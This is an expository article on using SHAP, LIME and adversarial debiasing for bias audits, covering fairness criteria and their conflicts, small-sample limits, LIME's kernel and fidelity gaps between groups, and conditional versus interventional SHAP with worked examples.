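# SHAP, LIME and adversarial debiasing as bias audits: what they measure and where they fail

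## What a bias audit measures, and what each tool produces

A bias audit tests whether a system's decisions or errors differ between groups, in order to inform someone other than the system's developer, such as an employer who buys the system, a regulator, a court or the public. None of the three tools does this, although discussions of algorithmic fairness often list them together as ways to check a model for bias or remove it. SHAP and LIME explain the predictions of machine-learning models. For a single prediction, such as a refused loan, each returns a list of numbers showing how much each input contributed to the result. Adversarial debiasing trains a model so that a person's group is harder to infer from its predictions.

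### Protected attributes and proxies

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex or age, on which the law or an ethical standard restricts unequal treatment. Direct discrimination, which American lawyers call disparate treatment, means treating people worse because of that attribute. Indirect discrimination, or disparate impact, occurs when a rule does not use the attribute but still puts one group at a disadvantage. For example, a lender discriminates directly if it subtracts points from every woman's score. It may discriminate indirectly if it subtracts points for part-time work and more women than men work part-time. Whether the part-time rule is unlawful depends on the jurisdiction and the lender's reasons for it.

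In this example, part-time work is a proxy, which is an input that carries information about the protected attribute without being that attribute. Postcodes are the usual example because in many cities they carry a good deal of information about race. Deleting the protected attribute from the data does little because the proxies remain. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call this strategy "fairness through unawareness" and reject it because other features usually encode the missing attribute redundantly. Even when no single feature predicts a person's sex well, dozens of weakly correlated features, such as those in a browsing history, can together predict it with high accuracy.

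Deleting a protected attribute from a model's inputs can even increase the influence of features correlated with it, an effect that *Explanations as Bias Detectors* (Papanikou, Pla Karidi et al., 2025) describes as "induced discrimination". An auditor therefore needs data on each person's group even when the model does not use it, and a developer's assurance that race is not an input does not establish whether the model's results are fair.

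### The criteria and their formulas

The standard criteria use each person's group (A), the system's decision (Ŷ, which is 1 if favourable and 0 if not) and the true outcome that the system is supposed to predict (Y), such as repaying a loan or doing a job well. The invented figures below describe a hiring system and two groups of 100 applicants. "Qualified" means Y = 1.

| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
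| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Selected | 50 | 30 |
| Qualified applicants | 60 | 28 |
| Qualified and selected | 45 | 21 |
| Unqualified applicants | 40 | 72 |
| Unqualified and selected | 5 | 9 |

The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision:

selection rate of group a = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a)

Here it is 50 percent for group a and 30 percent for group b. The impact ratio divides one group's selection rate by that of the most favoured group:

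impact ratio of group b = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b) / P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6

Demographic parity holds when the selection rates are equal, so that every impact ratio is 1:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

None of this requires knowing Y, which is a large practical advantage because an employer rarely finds out whether the applicants it turned away would have done the job well. *The Rules of the City of New York* defines both the selection rate and the impact ratio this way for audits of automated hiring tools. For tools that output a score, the city replaces the selection rate with a scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample.

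Ignoring Y has a price, though. As Hardt and colleagues point out, a firm could choose carefully among the applicants of one group, pick unqualified people from the other at the same rate, and still satisfy demographic parity. The criterion also rules out a perfect predictor whenever the groups differ in how often Y = 1. They proposed two alternatives that compare people with the same true outcome. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates, the true positive rate being the share of qualified people whom the system selects:

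P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = b)

Equalized odds requires that and also equal false positive rates, the false positive rate being the share of unqualified people whom the system selects:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 1 and for y = 0

The hiring system in the table has a true positive rate of 75 percent in both groups (45 of 60, and 21 of 28) and a false positive rate of 12.5 percent in both (5 of 40, and 9 of 72). It therefore satisfies equalized odds exactly, but its impact ratio is 0.6. Judging whether the system is fair requires first deciding how far to trust the "qualified" labels. If Y comes from managers who underrated group b, equal error rates measured against their ratings are weak evidence of fairness.

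### Why the criteria conflict

A group's selection rate equals its true positive rate times its base rate (the share of the group with Y = 1), plus its false positive rate times the remaining share. If two groups have the same error rates but different base rates, their selection rates must differ, unless the system selects qualified and unqualified people at the same rate and so has no predictive value. In the example, only 28 qualified people applied from group b, so raising the group to 50 selections would mean selecting at least 22 unqualified people, which would raise its false positive rate to at least 31 percent.

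A related conflict affects risk scores. Calibration within groups means, for example, that about 70 percent of people with a score of 0.7 turn out to have the predicted outcome, whichever group they belong to. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves that a calibrated score can also give equal average scores, across groups, to people with the same true outcome only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. Meeting all the conditions approximately requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The theorem holds however the scores are produced, so neither a better algorithm nor a human judge can avoid the conflict.

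The dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will be arrested again, followed this pattern. Critics showed that it more often wrongly labelled black defendants high-risk and white defendants low-risk. Defenders replied that a given score meant the same probability of rearrest for both groups. Both findings can be correct, and we should expect something like them when base rates differ. The two measures also conflict in the hiring example, where the error rates match but 90 percent of the people selected from group a are qualified, compared with 70 percent from group b.

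### How much a small sample can establish

All of these quantities are estimates from a sample, and audits often have small samples for the groups that matter most. If an auditor has 20 applicants per group, with 10 selected from group a and 6 from group b, the impact ratio is still 0.6, but its 95 percent confidence interval, by the usual calculation on the logarithm of the ratio, runs from about 0.27 to 1.34. The data are therefore compatible with group b having roughly a quarter of group a's chance of selection, and also with its chance being a third higher than group a's. Two more selections from group b would have raised the ratio to 0.8. With 100 applicants per group and the same selection rates, the interval narrows to between 0.42 and 0.86, which excludes equality.

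The figure of 0.8 matters because, under the guidelines in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), US enforcement agencies generally regard a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact, with an exception for differences that rest on small numbers and are not statistically significant. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded in June that these guidelines embody an unconstitutional reading of the employment discrimination statute. The small-numbers exception is needed because small samples often produce low ratios by chance. If the true selection rate is 50 percent in both groups and the auditor draws 20 people from each, the lower rate falls below four-fifths of the higher one in about 46 percent of audits. *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule* found that the rule misses many real cases of discrimination and also flags a substantial fraction of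 fair practice.

Estimating error rates takes even more data. At group b's base rate, 20 applicants would include five or six qualified people, and the estimate of the true positive rate would depend only on them.

### What goes into each tool and what comes out

An audit of this kind needs only a table with columns for group, decision and, for the criteria that use it, outcome. Hardt and colleagues call such criteria "oblivious" because they don't depend on the features or on how the predictor works. An outside auditor can therefore compute them for a proprietary system from its records alone.

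LIME and SHAP each take a model that can be run on new inputs and one case to explain. They assign each input a number, called an attribution, as its contribution to the prediction. LIME gets these numbers from a simple model that imitates the complex one near that case, and SHAP gets them from a rule in game theory for dividing a joint result among players. For a refused loan, the output might be income −0.20, postcode −0.08 and years in current job +0.05. This is called a local explanation because it explains one prediction, not the whole model. The calculation doesn't use the true outcome, and it uses group membership only if that is one of the model's inputs. Selection rates can't be calculated from the explanation.

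A user can explain many cases and then average the attributions by group, a procedure that Papanikou and colleagues examine. This brings group labels into the analysis, but the result is still a comparison of what the model relied on for each group. If a lender's model has income as its only input, every attribution correctly falls on income, for men and women alike. The gap in approval rates between men and women could still be zero or very large, depending on what the applicants earn.

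Explanations are appealing because attributions can suggest where to look for a cause once an audit has found a gap. The audit result alone does not identify the cause. An impact ratio of 0.6, for example, does not show whether the gap comes from postcode, a badly chosen test or a real difference in experience. Hardt and colleagues proved that oblivious tests, which use only the joint statistics of predictions, outcomes and group membership, cannot distinguish some situations in which different causes produce identical statistics, even where most people would judge those situations differently.

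Adversarial debiasing produces a new model rather than describing or measuring an existing one. It takes training data consisting of inputs, true outcomes and group labels. During training, a second model, the adversary, learns to predict the group from the first model's output, and the training procedure adjusts the first model to make that prediction harder. In the version introduced in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018), the developer chooses in advance whether to pursue demographic parity, equal opportunity or equalized odds. Because these criteria conflict, a model that meets the chosen one will generally miss others. The new model may also miss the chosen one, which the developer can find out only by running it on test data and computing the rates. Zhang and colleagues note in a footnote that "debias" may not be quite the right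 word, since some bias can remain.

Debiasing of this sort also requires access to the training process, which an outside auditor or a customer seldom has. Papanikou and colleagues note that intervention is often no longer practical once a system is in use, which leaves auditing as the remaining option.

### The software, and how the tools came to be grouped together

Most people encounter these methods as free Python packages. LIME and SHAP each have a package of the same name, while adversarial debiasing comes inside larger fairness toolkits, chiefly AIF360 (AI Fairness 360), which IBM released, and Fairlearn, which began at Microsoft. *BiMi Sheets* (Defrance, Bied and colleagues, 2025) reviews the documentation of several such toolkits and lists 13 mitigation methods in AIF360 and four in Fairlearn, with an adversarial method in each. It counts any algorithmic intervention that aims to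 reduce bias as mitigation, and puts the number of published methods in the hundreds. AIF360 and Fairlearn also contain functions that compute selection rates, error rates and the gaps between groups. These functions do the auditing, so a user who runs only the debiasing routine changes the model without measuring its bias.

Zhang and colleagues designed adversarial debiasing for fairness research, around the fairness criteria of Hardt and his co-authors. LIME, from 2016, and SHAP, from 2017, came out of research on explaining opaque models in general. They became connected to fairness because nobody can trace a biased decision to its source without following how the model reached it, and a method that ranks the inputs seems to offer a remedy. Some researchers also used explanations to mitigate bias, by reducing the contribution of protected attributes to the model's decisions.

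Papanikou and colleagues describe the difference as one between distributive fairness, which concerns the outcomes groups receive, and procedural fairness, which concerns the process and inputs behind a decision. Most fairness metrics are distributive. Attributions bear on procedural fairness, but a person still has to judge which inputs are acceptable. For example, someone must decide whether a lender may use postcodes before a high attribution to postcode can be judged fair or unfair.

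## How LIME explains one decision, and how well it does so for different groups

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is "model-agnostic" because it works on any type of model. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced it to help people judge whether to trust a model's predictions. One of the paper's examples was a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "atheism" and got 94 percent of unseen posts right. The accuracy score did not reveal that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion, but a few LIME explanations made this obvious. "Posting" occurred in 22 percent of the training posts, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class.

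### The algorithm

To explain why a model refused one loan applicant, LIME goes through five steps:

1. It perturbs the case, making thousands of copies of the applicant with randomly altered features.
2. It queries the model on every copy and records the output, such as a probability of approval.
3. It weights each copy by its closeness to the real applicant.
4. It fits a simple model, usually a linear one with few features, to the weighted outputs. This is the surrogate model.
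5. It reports the surrogate's coefficients as the attributions.

Formally, the explanation of case x is the surrogate g, from a class of simple models G, that minimises

L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g)

Here f is the model to be explained, L is the loss, π_x is the weighting around x, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. The loss is a weighted sum of squared errors over the perturbed copies z:

L(f, g, π_x) = Σ π_x(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

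The surrogate works on z′, a simplified description of z, such as whether a word is present. The weights come from an exponential kernel:

π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

D is a distance and σ is the kernel width. A copy identical to the applicant has weight 1, one at distance σ has weight 0.37, and one at 2σ has weight 0.02. The penalty Ω is zero for a surrogate with at most K features and infinite for any other, so K caps the length of the explanation. Trying every set of K features would take too long, so LIME picks them with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero. It then refits the coefficients of the chosen features by weighted least squares.

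### One applicant, two kernel widths

Suppose a lender's model uses only income and approves anyone who earns at least 35,000, so it approves an applicant who earns 50,000. LIME would normally draw thousands of random incomes, but this example uses seven evenly spaced ones to keep the arithmetic short.

| Income (thousands) | Model's output | Weight with σ = 5 | Weight with σ = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
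| 20 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.37 |
| 30 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| 40 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.89 |
| 50 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 60 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.89 |
| 70 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| 80 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.37 |

Because the incomes lie symmetrically around 50, the coefficient on income is

Σ weight · (income − 50) · output / Σ weight · (income − 50)²

With the narrow kernel, only incomes from 40,000 to 60,000 count. The model approves all of them, so the coefficient is zero, and a reader would conclude that income played no part. With the wide kernel, the coefficient is 23.9 / 1,354, or about 0.018 per 1,000 of income, which a reader would take to mean that every extra 10,000 raises the chance of approval by 18 percentage points. Both are correct least-squares fits of the same model. The first measures whether a small change in income would alter the decision, and the second measures whether income matters over a broad range.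 Neither shows that the model has a single cut-off at 35,000.

For a second applicant, who earns 40,000, the same narrow kernel gives a coefficient of 0.05 instead of zero, because the copy at 30,000 falls below the cut-off. If most men in the data earned about 50,000 and most women about 40,000, LIME would attribute far more to income for women than for men, although the lender applies the same rule to everyone.

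Most users leave the width at its default. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, analysed the default version for tabular data, which cuts each numerical feature into quartiles, draws 5,000 samples and measures distance by counting the features whose quartile differs from the applicant's. At the default width they give, a sample that differs on every feature still carries roughly half the weight of one that matches on all of them, so the explanation is only loosely local. They proved that as the kernel widens, the coefficient of a feature approaches

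p/(p − 1) × (average output with the feature in the applicant's bin − average output overall)

where p is the number of bins, four by default. They also showed that the explanation depends on the applicant only through these bins. Two people at opposite ends of one income quartile get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, while two people a pound apart on either side of a boundary can get very different ones.

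Some results favour LIME. When the model is linear, the attributions are proportional to its true coefficients, and features that a model ignores get an attribution of zero, apart from noise. For decision trees, however, LIME can produce misleading artefacts. A coefficient can also become zero at certain kernel widths, which *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) calls the "switch-off" phenomenon. An auditor therefore can't treat a zero as proof that the model ignores a feature, because the width may have caused it.

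### Why repeated runs differ, and people who could not exist

LIME draws its samples at random, so a second run on the same applicant gives somewhat different coefficients and sometimes a different list of top features. Ribeiro and his co-authors described the method as "fairly robust to sampling noise". Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, using artificial data with eight features and six regions, where three known features determined the label within each region. They trained a random forest on the data and ran LIME 100 times on one point from each region.

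LIME's top three features varied from run to run. In several regions, LIME also mostly chose features that distinguish the regions and missed those that matter within them. When the researchers made the sampling range ten times narrower for a point in one of these regions, LIME picked the right features. More samples would not have fixed this second problem. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that the coefficients converge to fixed values as the number of samples grows, so extra samples reduce the noise, but those values are wrong if the range is badly chosen.

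The noise in LIME's explanations is sometimes small. In *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) found that repeated LIME runs agreed closely on three standard tabular datasets. Zhang, Song and colleagues also got stable results from a random forest they had trained to imitate the COMPAS risk scores. In 50 runs on each of two high-risk defendants, LIME consistently chose the same five features, including race and age. Zhang, Song and colleagues took this as a sign that COMPAS itself probably uses demographic features. That inference is weak because LIME was explaining the imitation, not COMPAS. The imitation had race as an input and could have used it as a stand-in for information that only COMPAS had.

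LIME also draws each feature independently by default. As Garreau and von Luxburg point out, features that are strongly correlated in the training data are therefore uncorrelated in the samples. Suppose a lender's inputs include age and years in current job. LIME picks a quartile for each at random, so one sample in sixteen, or about 310 out of 5,000, combines the youngest quarter of ages with the longest quarter of job tenures. Some of these samples will be 22-year-olds with 25 years in the same job. No such person appeared in the training data, so nothing constrains the model's output for them, but LIME still uses these outputs to fit the coefficients that the real applicant sees.

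### Fidelity, overall and by group

Fidelity is how closely the surrogate reproduces the predictions of the model it explains. A common measure is the share of cases in which the two reach the same decision. An explanation with high fidelity can still be wrong in some respects. In the income example, the wide-kernel surrogate matches the model at all seven incomes when its output is rounded to approve or refuse, but it describes a gradual effect that the model does not have. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) identifies a related failure, in which a LIME surrogate can be accurate on average over the whole neighbourhood but wrong for the cases that share the features the explanation names, which are the cases a reader has in mind.

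An average can also hide differences between groups. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured these differences on four datasets. For each dataset, they trained a logistic regression (a simple linear model) and a neural network, and explained both with LIME. They then compared the surrogate's decisions with the model's on people held out from training. The table gives the results in percentage points, averaged over five repetitions.

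| Dataset and prediction | Groups | Gap between groups, logistic regression | Gap between groups, neural network | Worst group's shortfall from the average, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: income above $50,000 | Sex | 2.4 | 20.6 | 6.9 |
| LSAC: law student passes the bar | Race (five groups) | 1.5 | 12.2 | 21.4 |
| MIMIC: patient dies in intensive care | Sex | 1.1 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Recidivism: defendant reoffends | Race (two groups) | 0.3 | 2.4 | 0.9 |

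The large gaps occur with neural networks on two of the four datasets. The LSAC figures come from a test set of about 2,000 people split into five groups, so the smallest groups have few cases. In Adult, perhaps unexpectedly, men must have been the group with less faithful explanations, because they make up about two-thirds of the dataset and the gap is 20.6 points while the worst shortfall is only 6.9.

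The size of the gap also depends on the measure. When Balagopalan and her co-authors scored the same surrogates by AUROC, a standard measure of how well they rank people, the Adult gap fell from 20.6 to 3.0 points. This suggests that much of the disagreement concerned people near the cut-off between the two decisions. SHAP showed no gap when it used every feature, because its attributions add up to the model's prediction by construction. People usually want short explanations, but when the explanations used fewer features, gaps appeared for SHAP and grew for LIME.

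Dai and her co-authors were less critical of LIME. They compared six explanation methods on German Credit, Student Performance and COMPAS data, each with a logistic regression and a neural network, and tested whether several aspects of explanation quality differed between groups. Of 162 combinations, 18.5 percent showed a statistically significant difference, compared with about 5 percent expected by chance. The share was 11.1 percent for LIME (three of 27, all with logistic regression) and 29.6 percent for SHAP.

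Much of the disagreement between the two studies comes from how they define fidelity. For neural networks, Dai and colleagues measured it by adding a little noise to every feature outside the explanation's top five and checking how far the prediction moved. An explanation does badly on this test if it leaves out features that matter, even when its surrogate reproduces every decision. Dai and colleagues also used only five random splits of the data for each comparison, too few to reliably detect moderate gaps between groups.

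### Data conditions that widen the gap

In *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024) investigated what causes LIME's fidelity to differ between groups. They simulated 20,000 people in two groups, varied one property of the data at a time, and measured the gap in fidelity.

- **Sample size.** They varied the disadvantaged group's share of the training data from 5 to 50 percent. The gap stayed near 0.2 points when the model did not use group membership and never exceeded 1.6 points when it did.
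- **Covariate shift**, where the training data cover a different range of people from the test data. They removed disadvantaged people with low values of one feature from training. When only 20 percent of the range overlapped, the gap for a neural network that used group membership was about 4.5 points, compared with 0.2 at full overlap.
- **Concept shift**, where the same feature predicts the outcome differently in each group. This had by far the largest effect. In its strongest form, the gap was 27.6 points for a neural network without group membership as an input and 5.9 points for one with it.
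- **Omitted variables.** Leaving out a feature with a strong direct effect on the outcome raised the neural network's gap from 0.1 to about 1.6 points.

In these simulations, collecting more data on a poorly served group, the obvious remedy, did little when the model ignored group membership. Deleting the protected attribute also had a drawback under concept shift, because the network without it was much harder to explain faithfully for one group.

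For logistic regression, the fidelity gap stayed below 0.6 points even under the strongest concept shift, while accuracy diverged between the groups. A linear surrogate can closely match a linear model's predictions for everyone, including people for whom those predictions are wrong. A small fidelity gap is therefore no evidence that the model treats groups alike.

Two results on real data, from the Adult dataset, run opposite to the simulations. Including sex as an input to the neural network gave a larger gap (7.8 points) than excluding it (6.7), and including nationality gave a larger gap (8.3) than excluding it (7.0). The paper's abstract nevertheless describes the Adult findings on these two conditions as consistent with the simulations. Mhasawade and colleagues suggest that the causal structure of Adult differs from that of their simulated data. Their Adult gaps are also well below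 the 20.6 points in the earlier study, which used different LIME settings and a different network. The four conditions are worth checking as possible causes of a gap, but an auditor can't predict the size or even the direction of their effect on a new dataset.

### Attempts to close the gap, and later tests

Balagopalan et al. tried to reduce LIME's gaps between groups with Just Train Twice, which fits the surrogate once, then refits it with extra weight on the samples it got wrong. This reduced the gaps for neural networks on Adult, LSAC and MIMIC, but not on the recidivism data, and gaps of one to two points remained in some cases. They also tested a different kind of explanation, a small decision tree that imitates the whole model, by balancing the groups in the data used to fit the tree. Balancing did not help consistently, and it widened the gap substantially for one model.

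They also changed the model being explained, using adversarial debiasing to bring the groups' selection rates closer together. On LSAC, the imitating tree's accuracy gap fell from 7.4 points to 0.8, but its gap on the ranking measure rose from 5.8 points to 7.0. When they pushed the LSAC model close to demographic parity, it predicted a pass for over 99 percent of students. A model that gives nearly everyone the same answer is easy to imitate equally well for all groups, so the fidelity gap can close because the model has become useless.

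The largest later test, *Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025), applied six explanation methods to five language models, mostly on pairs of sentences that differ only in gendered words. Explanation quality differed significantly between male and female sentences in 72.4 percent of the 5,040 combinations of model, data, method, measure and run. For LIME, 57 percent of combinations showed a significant difference that also passed the study's effect-size threshold, which statisticians conventionally call small. Differences remained common when the researchers trained two models from scratch on perfectly balanced sentences, so biased training data cannot be the whole cause. These rates probably overstate what an auditor of a lending or hiring model would see. They were highest when the model's task was to identify gender, where the gendered word was itself the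 answer, and lower on COMPAS records converted to text.

*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) examines explanations that language models write in prose. It traces gaps in faithfulness between groups to errors that do not depend on the person's group itself but occur with feature values more common in one group than another. The example of the two loan applicants above is similar, because one rule and one explanation method produce different results when the groups have different incomes. In *GESD*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) propose a measure of how much the stability of explanations differs between groups, and a training method that optimises this measure together with accuracy and outcome fairness. They report improvements on several benchmarks.

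### What a fidelity gap means for an auditor

Suppose an auditor averages LIME's attributions and finds that postcode counts against group b twice as much as against group a. The model may rely more on postcode for group b, but the groups may also be at different distances from a cut-off, or the surrogates may be less accurate for one of them. Before drawing a conclusion, the auditor should at least report fidelity for each group and repeat the comparison with several kernel widths and random seeds. If the difference appears at only one width, it results from LIME's settings and is little evidence about the lender.

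Surrogates with equal fidelity for two groups can still misstate the difference in selection rates between them, because the direction of the errors matters. Balagopalan and colleagues proved that the size of this misstatement equals the difference between the groups' average signed errors. Take the hiring system from the previous section, which selects 50 of 100 applicants from group a and 30 of 100 from group b. Suppose the surrogates wrongly reject four of the selected applicants in group a and wrongly select four of the rejected ones in group b. Fidelity is 96 percent in both groups, so the fidelity gap is zero. But the surrogates' selection rates are 46 and 34 percent, which gives an impact ratio of 0.74 when the true one is 0.6.

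A large accuracy gap can also occur with a small difference in average signed error. In the Adult results for the neural network, the accuracy gap was 20.6 points, but the difference in average signed error was only 0.8 points. The surrogates' predictions differed from the model's much more often for men than for women, but errors in opposite directions largely cancelled out.

The harm to the people affected depends on how decision-makers use the explanations. Balagopalan and her co-authors simulated an admissions officer who relies on a model and its explanations, and found that larger fidelity gaps made the accuracy of admissions decisions less equal across groups. They based the officer's behaviour on a study of a different task, and they say that only experiments with real users could confirm the result.

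*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey by the researchers who proposed GESD, covers more than 300 publications. It argues that explanations fitted after training, however good, cannot certify that a model's reasoning is fair. Auditors don't need these explanations to compare selection and error rates, because anyone with enough access to run LIME can also record the model's decisions and compare the groups directly.

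## How SHAP divides a prediction among features

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) divides a prediction among features using a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The players are the model's features, and the winnings are the difference between one person's score and the average score. Applying the rule requires the model's output when it has only some of its features. Most models can't run with features missing, so the user, or whoever wrote the software, has to decide how to fill them in. LIME's attributions also depend on settings that its user chooses, such as the kernel width. In SHAP, the method of filling in missing features can determine whether race gets a share of a prediction from a model that doesn't use race.

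### The Shapley formula and its axioms

Let v(S) be the payoff that a set of features S achieves without the others. With n features in all, the attribution of feature i is

φ_i = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The second bracket is the change in payoff when feature i joins the set. The first is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. In other words, the formula reveals the features one at a time in every possible order, records how much the payoff changes when feature i appears, and averages those changes. Ten features have 1,024 subsets and thirty have more than a billion, so software usually works from a sample.

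The Shapley value is the only division that satisfies four axioms:

- **Efficiency.** The attributions add up to the whole payoff.
- **Symmetry.** Two features that add the same amount to every set get the same attribution.
- **Dummy.** A feature that adds nothing to any set gets zero.
- **Additivity.** If a payoff is the sum of two others, each feature's attribution is the sum of its attributions for those two.

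Additivity is the hardest Shapley axiom to justify for explanations. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) point out in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that it suits models that add up separate effects but can be uninformative for others. If a model multiplies together independent inputs that each average zero, every input gets an equal share of the score, even when one is far larger than the rest.

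SHAP is usually used to divide one person's score among the features, but the Shapley formula works for any payoff. *Shapley meets Rawls* (Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard, 2026), for example, uses it to divide a gap between groups, such as a difference in acceptance rates.

### How Lundberg and Lee apply the formula to a model

Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). They noticed that LIME and five other methods all explain a prediction as a constant plus one number per feature, and they proved that only one explanation of this form has three properties. Local accuracy means the constant and the feature numbers add up exactly to the prediction. Missingness means an absent feature gets zero. Consistency means that if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every set of other features, its number doesn't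 fall. The numbers that satisfy all three are the Shapley values.

LIME's usual settings don't produce these values, but its method can. Lundberg and Lee showed that a weighted linear regression returns the Shapley values if each set of features S has the weight

(n − 1) / [C(n, |S|) · |S| · (n − |S|)]

where C(n, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. With ten features, a set of one feature gets 70 times the weight of a set of five. They named this procedure Kernel SHAP.

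For a linear model with independent features, SHAP values can be calculated without sampling, because a feature's attribution is its coefficient times the difference between the person's value and the average value. If a lender's model adds 0.004 to the score for every 1,000 of income, and average income is 40,000, an applicant who earns 50,000 gets an attribution of +0.04 for income.

The uniqueness proof applies only for a fixed v. In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) compared several methods that define v differently but are all presented as justified by the Shapley axioms. They found that the methods gave clearly different attributions for the same prediction, even when calculated exactly.

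### Two ways to fill in missing features

In SHAP, v(S) is the model's expected output given only the features in S. Subtracting the average output from every v(S), so that the empty set has a payoff of zero, changes none of the attributions. Researchers have proposed two main ways to calculate that expectation.

Conditional SHAP averages the model's output over people who share the applicant's values for the features in S:

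v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

Interventional SHAP keeps the applicant's values for the features in S and takes the remaining values from other people, whether or not those people resemble the applicant:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

The conditional and interventional expectations are equal if the features are independent. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional expectation, which is hard to compute, and then approximated it by assuming independence, which gives the interventional expectation. Both versions are therefore called SHAP.

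The difference matters most for proxies. Suppose a model's score equals a binary input that is a proxy for race. Race is a second binary input, which has no effect on the score but matches the proxy for 80 percent of people. Each input is 1 for half of people, so the average score is 0.5. An applicant with both inputs equal to 1 scores 1, and SHAP divides the 0.5 above the average between the two inputs.

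| Features the model has | v(S), interventional | v(S), conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Race | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Proxy | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Only the row for race differs between the two methods. Interventional SHAP draws the proxy's value from a random person, so it is 1 half the time. Conditional SHAP draws it from people whose race is also 1, so it is 1 for 80 percent of them. Two features can be added in two orders, and each order has a weight of one half. In the sums below, the first term is for the order in which the feature comes first.

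Interventional:

- proxy = ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 0.5) = 0.5
- race = ½(0.5 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0

Conditional:

- proxy = ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 0.8) = 0.35
- race = ½(0.8 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.15

An auditor can use interventional SHAP to check whether the model uses race as an input. This model doesn't, so race gets zero. Conditional SHAP shows whether race carries information about the score, which it does here because learning that an applicant's race is 1 raises the expected score from 0.5 to 0.8. Race gets half of that increase, or 0.15, because SHAP averages over both orders in which race and the proxy can be added, and race adds nothing when the proxy comes first.

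Neither number measures the gap in outcomes. If a score of 1 means approval, 80 percent of one group and 20 percent of the other are approved, so the impact ratio is 0.25.

### The arguments for each version

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the interventional version is the right one. In a similar example, where the two inputs always agree, they show that conditional SHAP gives each input 0.25 although the model ignores one of them. This doesn't break the dummy axiom, because the axiom concerns v, and the unused input does change v in the conditional version. The axiom therefore doesn't guarantee that a feature with a non-zero attribution affects the model. They add that explaining an algorithm means asking how its output would change if someone set an input to a different value. Setting one input by hand leaves the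 others as they were, so the missing ones should come from their ordinary distribution.

The usual objection to interventional SHAP is that it runs the model on unrealistic inputs. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model with three features, the third of which is the product of the other two. Interventional SHAP combines one person's first two values with another person's third, which almost always produces an impossible case. As with LIME, the model's outputs for such cases still affect the attributions. A dishonest developer can exploit this. Kumar and colleagues cite Slack and co-authors, who built models that discriminate on real people's data but not on the artificial cases that Kernel SHAP generates.

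Conditional SHAP avoids impossible cases but needs an estimate of how every set of features relates to the rest. When there are many features, few or no other people in the data match the applicant. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) shows that conditional SHAP is very sensitive to this sparsity.

Its results also depend on which columns the auditor includes. Suppose the data in the example above contain a second column that always matches race. Neither race column affects the model, but the proxy's attribution falls from 0.35 to 0.30, and each race column gets 0.10, which raises the total for race from 0.15 to 0.20. Kumar and colleagues warn that two fairness audits of the same function could disagree for this reason.

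Conditional SHAP can also understate the direct use of a protected attribute. Merrick and Taly describe a moving company whose model hires every man and no women. Half the applicants are men who lift well, 40 percent are men who do not, and 10 percent are women who do not. For a man who lifts well, conditional SHAP assigns 0.05 each to sex and lifting ability, as if the model relied equally on both. Interventional SHAP assigns 0.10 to sex and zero to lifting ability. An employer could present the conditional result as evidence that lifting ability mattered.

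Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that the right choice between the two versions depends on the purpose. They tested both on a model of loan defaults. For each applicant, they ranked the features by attribution and set the top ones to their average values, one after another. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking. That result was close to guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's interventional attribution is exactly how much the prediction falls when that feature is set to its average.

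Their second experiment is more informative about the conditional version. They took real data on 1,000 genes, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them chosen at random, and trained a model that tends to select one gene from each correlated group. Conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 genes because it gave credit to correlated genes that the model had passed over. This is useful to a researcher looking for genes, but not to a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what the bank's model used.

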